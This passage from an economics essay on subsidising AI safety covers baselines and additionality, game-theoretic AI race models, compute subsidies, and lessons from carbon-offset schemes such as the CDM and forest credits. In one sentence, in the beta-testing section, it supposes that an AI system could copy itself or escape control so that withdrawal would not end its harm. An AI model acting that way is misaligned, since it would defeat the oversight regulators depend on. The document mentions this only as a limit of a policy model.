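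The world without the company is the baseline that best fits some developers' reasons for building AI. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes the reasoning behind Anthropic, the AI company that Amodei runs. By building AI carefully, Anthropic could make the overall risk lower than if it didn't exist. Other companies could adopt the safety methods it publishes, and might copy its practices to compete for employees. Amodei was explaining a strategy, not asking for a subsidy, and acknowledges that being ahead gives the company more influence on its rivals but also speeds up the field.

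Setting the subsidy would require estimates of both effects. Suppose the table's baseline of 13 assumes that, without the company, rivals would add 17 basis points of risk because they would have its customers but lack its safety methods, and would remove 4 because they would be less hurried. If they would really remove 8, the baseline is 9, and the company owes $340 billion instead of receiving $1.02 trillion, even though its model has not changed.

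Soares raised a similar difficulty about apocalypse insurance. A developer might want to pay its premiums by borrowing against the value its AI will create. Soares asked whether the developer should be able to count all of that value or only the small part that wouldn't exist without it, since a slightly safer group might offer the same gains a little later. It seems consistent that a company that discounts its risks because another developer would have built the model anyway should discount its benefits too. If that other developer would have been safer, the company's baseline is below 10 and it owes money.

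These individual comparisons also don't sum to the total reduction across companies. If a safety measure removes 6 units of risk only when two companies both adopt it, each can truthfully say that risk would be 6 units higher if it had not adopted the measure, so the government would pay for 12 units instead of 6.

If the baseline is no risky model at all, the government doesn't have to guess anyone's plans. But for the company in the table, this baseline turns the subsidy into an ordinary Pigouvian charge, which no company would volunteer to pay. The subsidy could still reward a firm that makes only security tools and lowers the risk from other people's attacks. The government would have to estimate what attackers would have done without the tools, but it wouldn't have to credit the firm for a dangerous product it decided not to build.

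### Developers who believe they are safe

A developer's private information includes its opinions, which may be sincerely wrong. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, model a developer who is more optimistic than the public about the harm its algorithm does to outsiders. The developer can sell the algorithm to everyone immediately or first run a beta test by selling it to a limited number of people. A bigger test is more likely to reveal the harm but also causes more harm while it lasts. After a test, the developer can release the algorithm widely or withdraw it.

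Suppose a full release would earn the developer 30. The regulator expects the release to cause 50 in harm, while the developer expects 10. If the regulator taxes whatever harm occurs, the developer will still go ahead, because it expects to pay 10 and keep 20. An upfront tax of 50, based on the regulator's estimate, would stop the release.

The advance tax works less well for the beta test. An optimistic developer thinks a test will probably lead to a profitable release, so it wants to test on too many people. The tax that would correct this depends on how optimistic the developer is. If the regulator asks, the developer gains by pretending to be more pessimistic, since a cautious developer needs less correction and pays a lower tax. In an earlier version of the paper, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2025) show that when the regulator can't observe these beliefs, the best single tax rate is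 right only on average across developers.

Their solution is to limit the number of people in the test, look at the results, and then approve the algorithm or order its withdrawal. In the model, this produces the best outcome without requiring anyone to know what the developer believes, because an optimistic developer will test on as many people as the limit allows. However, the model assumes that withdrawing an algorithm ends its harm. Withdrawal might not stop a system that could copy itself or escape control, so a test of such a system would need to be safe before it started.

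Subsidies face the same difficulty. Suppose the government offers the developer in the example 50 minus the harm that occurs. The developer expects to make 30 + 40 = 70 by releasing the algorithm and 50 by holding it back, so it releases. If the government instead subtracts its own estimate of the harm, releasing brings 30 and holding back brings 50. The government therefore has to base the subsidy on an estimate it makes beforehand, and the subsidy will still lead to tests of the wrong size. Feigning pessimism may also become more profitable, because it supports a higher baseline.

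The 2025 version does mention a subsidy that works, which is a bonus for developers that choose exactly the test size the regulator has calculated. The bonus must be large enough to persuade even the most optimistic developers. It needs no baseline, but it amounts to a prize for obeying a rule, and it might pay developers for tests they would have run anyway. For example, Anthropic received no subsidy for Project Glasswing, its restricted release of the Claude Mythos model in April 2026, which Guerreiro and colleagues cite as a real case of a developer choosing to beta test.

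### What the remedies give up

The simplest remedy is to set the baseline low. In Montero's model, a government that controls only the volunteers' baseline should lower it until the savings on false credits balance the loss of low-cost reductions from polluters that no longer join. In the three-developer example, High, and perhaps Mid, would not join. The loss would be larger if the developers with the most risk also had the most low-cost precautions available.

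Montero finds that a government can do better if it also sets compulsory limits for other polluters. It can then give volunteers a generous baseline and tighten the compulsory limits by the number of false credits it expects. This works when there are enough participants for their individual differences from the forecast to average out. With only a few leading AI developers, one developer's difference could make the forecast wrong.

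Another common proposal is to discount the credits, paying for only part of each claimed unit in case some are false. This often makes the problem worse. With a baseline of 6 and a price of 0.6, Low and Mid find it worthwhile to cut their risk, and the government pays 3.6 for 4 real units. If a discount lowers the price to 0.4, the cut costs more than it earns. Mid drops out, while Low joins without cutting anything and collects 0.8 for the 2 units between its ordinary risk and the baseline, so the government pays less but only for false credits.

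In *Scale and Transfers in International Emissions Offset Programs*, van Benthem and Kerr (2013) prove that, for individual plots of forest, a lower price never reduces the share of false credits, because owners of land that was never in danger will accept almost any payment. Strict baselines usually reduce that share, but they also lose real reductions. They conclude that offsets can improve on doing nothing but never reach the ideal outcome.

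The preferred remedy is to make participants larger. Suppose Low, Mid and High must join as a group or not at all, with a combined baseline of 18, or 6 each. Together they would cause 20 units without a subsidy and can reduce that to 14. They spend 3, receive 4 and remove 6 real units. If the government offered each of them the same baseline separately, it would pay 6 and get a real reduction of only 4 units. Low would object to joining the group, since it would make a profit of 3 on its own.

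In van Benthem and Kerr's simulations, the share of false credits falls from 45% when owners enroll single plots to 27% for groups of ten and 2% for groups of a hundred. Much of this drop depends on prediction errors cancelling out within a group. When neighbouring plots have nearly the same returns and prediction errors, the share for groups of a hundred is 38%. There are few AI developers, and an official who misjudges the danger of the next generation of models is likely to misjudge it for all of them.

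Instead of setting a price, a government could hold a reverse auction, in which developers compete to offer reductions for the least money. *Asymmetric information and contract design for payments for environmental services* lists auctions as one of three ways to deal with landowners' hidden costs, along with gathering better data and offering a menu of contracts. But a low bid can mean either that a reduction is cheap or that it would have happened anyway. A developer that has already abandoned a dangerous project can offer to cancel it for almost nothing, and will underbid one that would have to give up something valuable.

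A menu has a similar limitation. It can separate developers that have different costs, but it can't separate Low from High, because an extra unit of baseline is worth the same to both. If the government offers a high baseline for a fee that High is willing to pay, Low will pay it too.

The worry about cheap bids is realistic. American conservation auctions pay landowners to change how they use their land, and *Additionality and Asymmetric Information in Environmental Markets* finds that three of every four winners near the cut-off would have made the change without payment. It proposes scoring each bid on its cost and its expected effect, using what the buyer can observe about the bidder. To do this for AI, officials would need data on many similar developers, and there are few such developers.

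The government could also delay payment for several years and claw back money if the reduction doesn't last. During the delay, officials could see whether a safeguard soon stops working and adjust the baseline for surprises like the Wyoming coal, but they still wouldn't learn what the developer originally intended. Delay also makes the payment worth less to the developer. To a company that needs a 10% annual return, a dollar in eight years is worth 47 cents today, which in the three-developer example is little enough that Low would join without cutting its risk.

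Clawback is limited by how much a company can lose. When Guerreiro and colleagues cap a developer's tax at its sales revenue, a tax on actual harm fails even if everyone agrees about the risk, because the developer ignores any harm beyond the cap. A government that only claws back subsidies can recover no more than it paid. An optimistic developer would also worry little about clawback, since it expects to keep the money.

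A more radical change is to drop individual baselines and charge every developer for its risk, then refund all the money to the industry. If *t* is the charge per unit, *r* a developer's risk, *R* the industry's total risk and *s* the developer's share of the refund, the developer pays

*t* × (*r* − *s* × *R*)

With equal shares, each developer pays or receives money according to how far its risk is above or below the industry average. Suppose Low, Mid and High cut their risks to 2, 4 and 8, and the charge is 1 per unit of risk. The average is 4⅔, so Low receives 2⅔, Mid receives ⅔ and High pays 3⅓. The government spends nothing, and nobody has to guess what any developer would have done otherwise. But participation is no longer voluntary, so the scheme loses much of a subsidy's political appeal.

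In a small industry, refunds also weaken the incentive. When one of three equal developers removes a unit of risk, it saves 1 in charges but loses ⅓ in refunds, so it gains only ⅔. The government could correct this by raising the charge to 1.5. More awkwardly, each developer's refund also shrinks when its rivals become safer. At $340 billion per basis point, a company that published a method removing one basis point of risk from a rival would lose about $113 billion in refunds. The government would have to pay that much for the publication just to cancel the loss. Amodei's account of how Anthropic lowers risk depends on such sharing.

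Sweden charges power and heating plants for their nitrogen oxide emissions and refunds the money in proportion to the useful energy each plant produces. Millock and Nauges report in *Ex Post Evaluation of an Earmarked Tax on Air Pollution* that average emission rates at about 200 plants fell by 40% between 1992 and 1998, though that figure doesn't separate the effect of the charge from other changes. France instead returned much of its air pollution tax as subsidies for clean-up equipment. Millock and Nauges studied 226 French plants and found that the tax lowered emissions but the subsidies generally raised them by more. They attribute this to cheaper clean-up equipment letting plants burn more fuel.

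The Swedish method depends on a sensible measure of output. Refunds in proportion to energy produced encourage plants to produce more energy, and refunds in proportion to AI sales or computing power would likewise encourage developers to sell or run more AI. Millock and Nauges cite research showing that encouraging output can be useful where a few firms keep it low to raise prices, and Meunier, Montero and Ponssard (2016), in *Output-based allocations in pollution markets with uncertainty and self-selection*, find a case for it when demand and supply are volatile. For AI, more output could increase catastrophic risk. Equal refunds for every developer would not reward output, but they would pay a new company with a tiny product as much as an industry leader, and so attract companies that enter only for the refund.

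## Models of an AI race with rewards and penalties

A subsidy for one AI developer also affects its competitors. If the money helps a careful company pull ahead, the others may neglect safety to catch up, or they may fall so far behind that they stop trying. Researchers have built several formal models of AI races to work out when each happens. In most of them, safety work takes time, money or computing power that a developer could have used to get ahead.

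### Rewarding safe developers with speed

*Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2021) models two teams racing to build an AI that will dominate some field. In each round, a team plays either SAFE or UNSAFE. SAFE costs *c* and moves the team forward at speed 1, while UNSAFE costs nothing and moves it at speed *s* > 1. Both teams earn a little along the way, and the winner takes a large prize *B*, which the teams split if they finish together. A team that plays UNSAFE throughout has a probability *q* of a disaster that wipes out everything it has earned.

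If *s* = 1.5, *q* = 50% and the prize is worth 100 for each round that a safe team needs to finish, two safe teams expect 50 each per round. If one switches to UNSAFE, it always wins, finishes in two-thirds as many rounds and has a 50% chance of keeping its winnings, so it expects 75 per round. Its rival gets almost nothing. If both are unsafe, each expects 37.5. Each team does better by being unsafe whatever the other does, but both do better if both are safe than if both are unsafe.

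This conflict arises only when the chance of disaster is neither very low nor very high. With *s* = 1.5, the three regions of the model are:

| Chance of disaster | Better for the two teams together | What teams tend to learn |
|---|---|---|
| Below 33% | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| 33% to 78% | Safe | Unsafe |
| Above 78% | Safe | Safe |

At the lower boundary, 1 − 1/*s*, the extra speed exactly offsets the chance of losing everything. At the upper boundary, 1 − 1/(3*s*), a team that thinks its rival is equally likely to be safe or unsafe expects to do equally well by being safe or unsafe itself. Han and colleagues argue that only the middle region needs intervention, because elsewhere the teams already do what is best for them as a group.

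That argument doesn't carry over well to catastrophic risk. In the model, the unsafe team loses its winnings in a disaster but bystanders aren't harmed, so a 30% chance of disaster counts as acceptable. If the disaster could kill people outside the race, the lower boundary would fall, perhaps close to zero, and many more situations would call for intervention.

The teams themselves hand out the rewards and penalties. A safe team can slow an unsafe rival, for instance by reporting its misconduct or refusing to collaborate, or it can speed up a safe rival by sharing knowledge or staff. Either action also slows the team that takes it. Let *a* be the speed that team gives up and *g* the speed its rival loses or gains.

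Penalties can work even when they slow both teams equally. If *a* and *g* are both at least *s*, neither team can ever finish, and punishing beats being unsafe throughout the middle region. With a weaker penalty, punishing beats being unsafe when

*q* > 1 − 1/(*s* + 2*W*/*R*)

where *W* is the average number of rounds in a race between safe teams and *R* is the number of rounds the race lasts with the penalty. If *W* is 100 and the penalty takes 1.125 off each team's speed, the boundary falls from 78% to 56%.

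Rewards have to add more speed than they cost. Rewarding beats being unsafe when

*q* > 1 − (1 + *g* − *a*)/(3*s*)

so a reward that costs 1.5 and adds 3 lowers the boundary to 44%. But a safe team that accepts rewards without giving any does better still. Teams that give rewards therefore die out, leaving ordinary safe teams that unsafe ones can beat. In the simulations, penalties suppress unsafe conduct in the middle region at least as well as rewards do, except when rewards are expensive to give and add much more speed than they cost. A government could get around the free-riding by paying for the rewards out of taxes.

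Penalties can also suppress fast, unsafe development when it is better for everyone in the model. If disaster is unlikely, and a penalty takes little from the punisher but slows its target a lot, punishers can beat unsafe teams. Han and colleagues call this over-regulation. Rewards don't cause it, but only because the free-riding problem leaves them with little lasting effect when disaster is unlikely.

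They conclude that rewards are the safer choice when nobody knows how dangerous a technology is, and that penalties may work better when the danger is known to be high. This seems sensible for a product whose failure ruins its maker. It is harder to accept when the risk is extinction, because slowing a harmless project is a much smaller mistake than failing to stop a deadly one.

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of people choose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development without knowing how long the race would last. They attribute unsafe choices to early momentum, the opponent's behaviour and fear of falling behind, rather than to a taste for risk alone. A reward that speeds up one developer could therefore make its rival less careful.

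### Subsidizing computing power

In *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023) study subsidies for computing power (compute), which governments could easily offer. In their model, each developer divides its compute between performance, which improves its chance of winning, and safety, which lowers the chance of a disaster that would hurt every developer. Because the recipient can spend the subsidy on either use, it isn't a payment per unit of risk removed, and it can increase the risk.

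Let α be the percentage by which safety improves when a developer adds 1% more compute to safety, and β the same for performance. Safety also gets harder as systems become more capable, so each 1% gain in performance lowers safety by θ%. If a developer multiplies both uses of compute by *k*, its safety changes by a factor of

*k*^(α − θβ)

Cheaper compute for everyone therefore lowers safety when θ is greater than α/β. For example, if α and β are both 0.5 and θ is 2, doubling all compute cuts the odds of avoiding a disaster by 29%. Developers might not expand both uses in proportion, but Jensen and colleagues find that the same rule holds when identical developers choose freely.

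A small subsidy for one developer can reduce total safety. If the subsidy is large enough, rivals can barely compete, so the recipient can stop worrying about performance and spend heavily on safety, and the chance of disaster falls towards zero. This depends on the developer wanting performance only to win. A company that wanted advanced AI as soon as possible for its own sake would keep pursuing performance even without rivals.

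The best recipient of a subsidy depends on how strongly safety and performance conflict. When the conflict is strong, subsidizing the more productive developer is better than subsidizing the one behind, because a bigger lead takes pressure off the leader. In the paper's example with a very strong conflict, giving no subsidy is better than subsidizing either developer. When the conflict is weak and any developer could cause a disaster, subsidizing the one behind is better, because it might otherwise cut corners.

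Jensen and colleagues model developers that disagree about how much compute safety requires. A developer that thinks safety requires little compute may mostly use a subsidy to race. If only the winner can cause a disaster and the disagreement is large enough, the government should subsidize the developer that thinks safety requires more. If the disagreement is smaller, subsidizing its more complacent rival can be better.

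The answer changes again if the developers differ in how much they would lose from a disaster. It is then often better to subsidize the one with less to lose, because it becomes more careful once it is ahead, while the other stays fairly careful even when it falls behind. These findings are patterns from solving the model with many combinations of parameter values, not proofs. They also suggest that a government could easily subsidize the wrong developer.

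### How much racing undoes a safety subsidy

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) quantifies how competitors respond. In its model, three identical companies race from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed, the transition takes 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. Both figures are assumptions taken from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. A common rule chosen to maximize the companies' joint payoff would lengthen the transition to 69 months and lower the chance of catastrophe to 6%.

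In Gan's model, each of the three companies normally ignores the damage that a catastrophe of its making would do to the other two. If each instead counted all the risk its own research adds, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 33%. Gan doesn't model a subsidy, but a Pigouvian charge or subsidy that covered only the other companies' losses would give the companies the same incentive. A price that also covered the public's losses would be far higher and would slow the companies further.

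Subsidizing safety research accomplishes less. If a subsidy made the research 25% more productive and no company changed its speed, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63%. But the companies respond by raising the share of compute they use for capabilities from 50% to 61%, so the chance falls only to 66%. A government that paid for 12 percentage points of reduction would get 9, over-crediting the research by about a third. Requiring every company to raise its safety share from 5% to 25% of compute leaves a 54% chance of catastrophe when they race, compared with 4% under a common rule.

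Paying a single company to slow down also has limited value. If one company adopts the pace of the common rule, its rivals slow down only partly and the chance of catastrophe is still 57%. Attracting a fourth company to the race raises the chance to 81%. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) likewise finds that the risk depends on market structure as well as on technical problems.

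Theorists disagree about whether greater danger would make the companies restrain themselves without any payment. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) models a race in which a catastrophe harms both rivals equally, no matter who causes it. If each expects the other to go ahead, holding back gives it no protection, so even an enormous catastrophe doesn't deter it. Tan considers two remedies, which are holding only the responsible developer liable and making the winner share its prize. Prize-sharing is closer to a subsidy, and it doesn't require a baseline to decide who gets paid.

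Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, are more hopeful because the two companies in their model can watch each other and pause at any time. The companies race when the danger is low and slow down to let safety catch up when it is high. At intermediate levels of danger, either pattern can sustain itself, so a temporary subsidy might be enough to move the companies from racing to restraint, though Fudenberg and Koh don't model one. Restraint is harder to sustain if companies can hide their newest systems for a while, because a company that cheats can then build a bigger lead before its rival reacts.

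### Visible conduct and similar companies

The other models mostly lack such secrecy. In Han and colleagues' race, every team sees what its rival did in the last round. They report similar results when unsafe teams may also be caught and lose a round's earnings, but no team collects a reward by merely looking safe. Jensen and colleagues assume the government knows each developer's productivity and beliefs, so adverse selection can't arise.

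The models also need no baseline, because Han and colleagues model rewards for all safe conduct, including conduct that would have occurred without the reward. When the chance of disaster is above 78%, teams learn to be safe anyway, so the rewards they receive produce no additional safe conduct.

Most of the models involve two or three companies that are identical or differ in one respect. Han and colleagues acknowledge that rich and poor teams may move at very different speeds. Jensen and colleagues don't let developers enter or leave. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* does consider exit, but it models everyday AI errors rather than catastrophes. In its model, minimum safety standards raise investment in safety, but strict ones cut profits and might lead the AI supplier to leave the market.

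### Whether slower is safer

In all these race models, speed is dangerous, at least beyond some point. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) argues that faster technological progress often lowers the total risk of extinction. If that is true of AI, a government that paid developers to delay could increase the risk.

One argument that faster growth can reduce total risk starts with state risk, the danger of living with a technology that already exists. Total risk then depends on how long the world spends at each dangerous stage. A stage with a 0.5% risk per year adds about 5% if it lasts ten years and about 2.5% if it lasts five. Staying at that stage forever makes catastrophe almost certain eventually. Faster growth also makes people richer, and richer people are willing to give up more for safety.

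Transition risk, the danger of developing something new, works differently. Trammell and Aschenbrenner let the risk per year rise with the speed of progress raised to a power ζ. Doubling the speed halves the time spent, so if safety policy doesn't change, the total risk is multiplied by

2^(ζ − 1)

If ζ is 1, each new technology is like a turn at Russian roulette, and taking the turns faster doesn't change the total risk. If ζ is 2, doubling the speed doubles the total risk. When the only risk comes from developing new technologies, stopping permanently is safest because it avoids all the remaining turns. In a later version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the safest growth rate is typically above zero and may easily be high.

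This conclusion concerns technology as a whole and assumes that governments respond sensibly to danger. Delaying the most dangerous AI systems while safety research continues is a narrower policy. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which safety improves over time, whether or not the technology is accelerated, and acceleration can reduce the chance of long-term survival to zero. They also note that supporting vaccines while discouraging tools for engineering pathogens may well do more good than speeding up or slowing down all research.

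For AI, much depends on what safety researchers learn during the delay. In Gan's race model, delaying by one month from the companies' racing pace lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 73%, because the extra safety knowledge reduces risk roughly four times as much as the extra month of exposure adds to it. If safety research produced no knowledge, slowing down would always raise the risk. Gan (2026) points out in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* that nobody has measured how much protection a month of safety research provides. The effect of a delay also depends on what the developer does while it waits. One pacing proposal would move all of a paused company's compute to serving customers, leaving none for safety research, while the danger from its existing models would continue.

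## What happened when carbon offsets were tried

The race models leave out baselines because they assume that everyone sees which developers are careful. Officials who run carbon credit schemes have had to set baselines for thousands of projects, and economists have since checked some of them. Much of the evidence comes from the Clean Development Mechanism (CDM), a United Nations scheme created under the 1997 Kyoto Protocol. It let companies in rich countries meet part of their emissions limits by buying credits from projects in poorer countries. Chen, Ryan and Xu (2025), in *Paying to pollute*, count more than 3,000 projects in 80 countries, which generated credits for 2.2 billion tonnes.

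The CDM's designers knew that people would seek credits for projects they were going to build anyway, so they required developers to calculate a project's yearly return with and without the credits. If a wind farm would return 10% without them and 13% with them, and the benchmark for a worthwhile investment was 12%, the farm counted as additional. This test was weak because the developer supplied the figures. Applications often relied on subjective arguments or left out the underlying data, and the authorities couldn't verify the results.

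### Wind farms that didn't need the money

In *Do Carbon Offsets Offset Carbon?*, Calel, Colmer and colleagues (2025) tested whether Indian wind farms that received carbon credits would have been built without them. To avoid estimating anyone's profits, they looked for pairs of farms in which the one without credits was plainly the worse investment. If somebody built the worse farm without credits, the better one very likely didn't need them either.

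For example, the CDM supported a 91.8-megawatt wind farm at Jangi, in Gujarat. Another developer finished a 7.5-megawatt farm ten miles away at Surajbari in the same year without CDM support. The Surajbari site was less windy, so each megawatt of capacity there would produce about 5% less power, and it was three miles further from a substation.

In an earlier version of the paper, by Calel, Colmer and colleagues (2021), a wind farm with credits failed the test if it was at least as large, as windy and as close to the grid as some farm without credits in the same state and year. Farms in the same state and year sold power at the same price and paid the same taxes, so these three features should show which was more profitable. Of the 472 farms with credits, 265 failed. They accounted for 28 million credits, or 52% of those approved for Indian wind power.

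The true share of credits that went to projects that would have been built anyway is probably higher, because the test catches only blatant cases. Suppose a wind farm with credits is ten times as large as a neighbour without them and much windier, but one mile further from the grid. It passes the test, although it would almost certainly have made money without credits. A profitable farm also passes if nobody built a comparable farm without credits in that state and year. Calel and colleagues chose Indian wind power because experts had expected the CDM to work particularly well there, so other kinds of project may have done worse.

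The 52% is a lower bound only if the three features determine which farm is the better investment. When Calel and colleagues assumed that the farms with credits were 20% less windy and 20% further from the grid than estimated, the share of credits going to farms that failed dropped to about a third. When they compared only farms with turbines from the same manufacturer, it dropped to about a fifth, which would still be a lot of false credits. Some of that second drop happens because stricter matching leaves fewer pairs to compare.

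They also compared the CDM with a lottery. In 100,000 simulations, they gave credits at random to the same number of farms each year, choosing from all the farms that developers had built. In 99.7% of the simulations, farms that failed the test received fewer credits than under the CDM. One plausible reason is that applying involves fixed costs, which matter less to a large and profitable farm. The comparison favours the CDM, because the lottery left out farms that went unbuilt for lack of credits, and these would have been good recipients.

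Polluters who bought the 28 million credits could emit 28 million extra tonnes. Applying the same rate to the whole CDM gives 6.1 billion tonnes, but this figure is less reliable because it assumes that every type of project in every country resembled Indian wind power. It also uses the 11.8 billion credits that the CDM might have issued by 2030. With the 2.2 billion that Chen and colleagues report, the result is about 1.1 billion tonnes.

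### Factories that grew

Chen and colleagues studied Chinese manufacturers that sold credits for projects such as capturing waste heat, using energy more efficiently and switching fuels. The manufacturers had predicted that their emissions would fall by 20%. Chen and colleagues used government data on fuel use and output to compare them with similar firms outside the CDM, and found that the credit sellers' emissions rose by 49% over four years. Emissions rose by 25% at firms that applied to the CDM and were rejected.

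Much of the 49% increase would have happened without the CDM, because firms that were about to expand were more likely to apply and to win approval. In Chen and colleagues' model, this selection accounts for 70% of the increase, or about 34 percentage points. The other 15 points come from firms that became more efficient and used the savings to produce more. Some of those 15 points would also have occurred without the CDM, because some firms would have bought the equipment anyway. The split depends on the model, since measured emissions per unit of output stayed flat.

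Both effects matter for the baseline. An official who assumes that a growing firm's emissions would have stayed level without the equipment will misjudge what the equipment achieved. Paying for equipment also differs from paying for lower emissions. Chen and colleagues put the private gains from the trade at $21 a tonne, of which Chinese firms got $7 and European buyers $14, and the climate damage at $89 a tonne. They estimate a total loss of about $65 billion, and recommend regulating the emissions of all firms instead of subsidizing technology for firms that volunteer.

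An AI developer about to train much larger models has more use for safety tools than one that isn't scaling up, so it would be more likely to apply for a subsidy. If the tools also made customers and regulators comfortable with wider use, the developer's total risk could rise even as its risk per user fell.

### Factories that made more waste

The most notorious CDM projects took place at factories making HCFC-22, a refrigerant. The process also creates HFC-23, a waste gas that the Kyoto rules treated as 11,700 times as harmful as the same weight of carbon dioxide. A factory could earn 11,700 credits by destroying one tonne of it. If the waste gas amounted to 3% of refrigerant output, destroying it could earn the factory 351 credits per tonne of refrigerant, worth $3,510 at $10 per credit.

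Wara (2007), in *Is the global carbon market working?*, calculated that producers could earn almost twice as much from credits for destroying the waste gas as from selling the refrigerant. The equipment to destroy the gas at all the factories in developing countries would have cost less than €100 million, while the credits were worth about €4.7 billion. The gap arose because the price was based on the harm the gas caused rather than the cost of preventing it. A subsidy for AI safety that paid $340 billion per basis point of risk reduction could create a similar gap.

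The CDM's board had foreseen part of the problem, so it admitted only factories that were already operating, and capped both the refrigerant output and the proportion of waste gas that could earn credits. Factories then treated the caps as targets. In *Perverse incentives under the CDM*, Schneider (2011) found that two factories generated much less HFC-23 during periods when they couldn't claim credits for it. The crediting rules also seemed to determine how much refrigerant factories made. A factory's waste rate depends partly on how carefully its engineers run the process, so a factory could easily keep the rate high without building anything.

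Russia provided a cleaner test. Its factories sold credits through Joint Implementation, a sister scheme for countries that had Kyoto limits of their own. *Perverse effects of carbon markets on HFC-23 and SF6 abatement projects in Russia* (Schneider and Kollmuss, 2015) examined every Russian project that destroyed HFC-23 or sulphur hexafluoride, another very potent gas. All of them increased their waste gas to unprecedented levels once the extra gas could earn credits, so they did the kind of harm that Chicago's stable builders had only threatened. Russia's government had little reason to object, because although each credit came out of the country's own emissions allowance, its emissions were so far below that allowance that it could give some away and still meet its limit.

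In 2011 the CDM's board lowered the maximum creditable waste from 3% of refrigerant output to 1%, though existing projects could keep the old rule until renewal. The European Union, the main buyer, stopped accepting the credits in 2013. Calel and colleagues remark that this kind of project was easy to ban once researchers had identified it.

Banning the credits removed the incentive to make extra waste gas, but also the payment for destroying what factories still produced. China and India later announced programmes to make their factories destroy the gas. *Increase in global emissions of HFC-23 despite near-total expected reductions* (Stanley et al., 2020) reports that these programmes should have cut global emissions by 87% between 2014 and 2017. Air samples showed that emissions rose instead, reaching the highest level ever recorded in 2018. Requiring factories to destroy the gas would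 have been far cheaper than the credits, but it would also have needed enforcement.

### Forests and the wider record

Forest projects have a different form of the baseline problem, because their owners receive credits for trees that somebody else might have cut down. West and colleagues (2023), in *Action needed to make carbon offsets from forest conservation work for climate change mitigation*, studied 26 project sites in six countries. For each site, they built a synthetic control, a weighted mix of similar unprotected areas that had lost forest at about the same rate before the project began. They used later losses in that mix to estimate how much forest the site would have lost without the project.

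Most of the projects had not significantly reduced deforestation. For the 18 with enough information about credits, only about 6% of the credits expected by 2020 matched a real reduction. Developers had often set baselines by assuming past deforestation would continue, which made the baselines too high wherever clearing slowed for other reasons. Verra, the organisation that certifies most such credits, objected that the comparison areas didn't reflect local conditions. That is a fair objection for any one site, but only a consistent bias across many sites could explain a gap this large.

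California used regional averages as baselines to keep developers from inventing their own. Forest owners could earn credits if their land held more carbon than its region's average. *Systematic over-crediting in California's forest carbon offsets program* (Badgley et al., 2022) found that the averages combined very different kinds of forest. Owners whose land naturally supported carbon-rich trees could collect credits without changing anything, and they joined in large numbers. This is the same adverse selection that let Low profit from a baseline it shared with Mid and High. Badgley and colleagues estimate that about 29% of the credits they analyzed were false.

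*Systematic assessment of the achieved emission reductions of carbon crediting projects* (Probst et al., 2024) gives the broadest estimate. It combines 14 studies covering 2,346 projects with 51 studies of similar work done without credits. The projects had received credits for cutting almost a billion tonnes of emissions, about a fifth of all credits issued. By its estimate, less than 16% of these credits represented real reductions.

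| Type of project | Share of credits that were real |
|---|---|
| HFC-23 destruction | 68% |
| Avoided deforestation | 25% |
| Sulphur hexafluoride destruction | 16% |
| Efficient cookstoves | 11% |
| Chinese wind power | No significant reduction |
| American forest management | No significant reduction |

The HFC-23 projects had the best results, despite their reputation. Hardly any plants would have bought an incinerator for the gas without being paid, so most of the destruction was additional, even though plants produced some of the gas just to earn credits for destroying it. Wind farms created no such perverse incentive, but many of them would have been built anyway. The overall figure might be somewhat too pessimistic if researchers tend to study projects they already distrust, and it is weak evidence about the four-fifths of credits outside the sample.

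Romm, Lezak and Alshamsi reviewed 25 years of evidence in 2025 and found that offset programmes often overstated their effect by five to ten times or more. In the Smith School of Enterprise and the Environment's summary of the review, *Carbon offsets have failed for 25 years* (2025), Lezak blames deep-seated problems rather than "a few bad apples". The reviewers want to phase out most credits, keeping those for removing carbon dioxide from the air and storing it permanently. They still support paying for forest projects, as long as the buyer doesn't use the payment to excuse its own emissions.

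### The Paris rules

The CDM no longer accepts new projects. Its successor is the Paris Agreement Crediting Mechanism, often called Article 6.4 after the relevant part of the 2015 treaty. Its baseline standard, UNFCCC's *Setting the baseline in mechanism methodologies*, took effect in May 2025. (The UNFCCC is the UN's climate body.) The standard offers three starting points:

- the emissions of the cleanest technology that is available and affordable in the area
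- the average emissions of the best performers among comparable activities, which can be the top 20% at most
- the project's own actual or past emissions, if there is little data on similar activities.

A baseline based on past emissions is then lowered by a deduction. Suppose a factory has been emitting 100,000 tonnes a year and expects to emit 60,000 after an upgrade. The deduction must be at least a tenth of the expected reduction, or 4,000 tonnes. If the uncertainty in the data is larger than that, the deduction equals the uncertainty. With a margin of error of 15%, the baseline falls to 85,000 tonnes and the factory earns 25,000 credits, instead of the 40,000 it would have earned without the deduction. In later years the baseline falls by at least another 1% annually. Baselines based on the other two starting points have no initial deduction but usually have the annual one.

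Each project must also estimate its emissions under business as usual, again cautiously, and repeat the estimate for every year of operation. If the estimate is lower than the baseline, the project must use the estimate instead. This improves on a fixed forecast because it would have accounted for a change like the spread of Wyoming coal, which made the American sulphur baselines outdated.

The deductions help less when a project lacks additionality. If the factory in the example had already decided on the upgrade, its true reduction is zero and all 25,000 credits are false. The mechanism has a separate additionality standard to screen out such cases. The Supervisory Body, which runs the mechanism, revised that standard in May 2026 and adopted a tool for checking whether a project would lock in high emissions for years, according to UNFCCC's *Draft annual report of the Supervisory Body* (2026).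 Carbon Mechanisms' *Key Outcomes of 19th Meeting of the Article 6.4 Supervisory Body* also describes a new investment analysis tool that developers can use to show that they need the revenue from credits. This analysis resembles the test the Indian wind farms passed, and it has the same weakness if officials can't check the developer's figures.

The baseline standard also encourages officials to use the same baseline for many projects to avoid selection bias. A shared baseline stops developers from picking a convenient forecast, but they can still choose whether to join, which is how California's forest owners exploited the regional averages.

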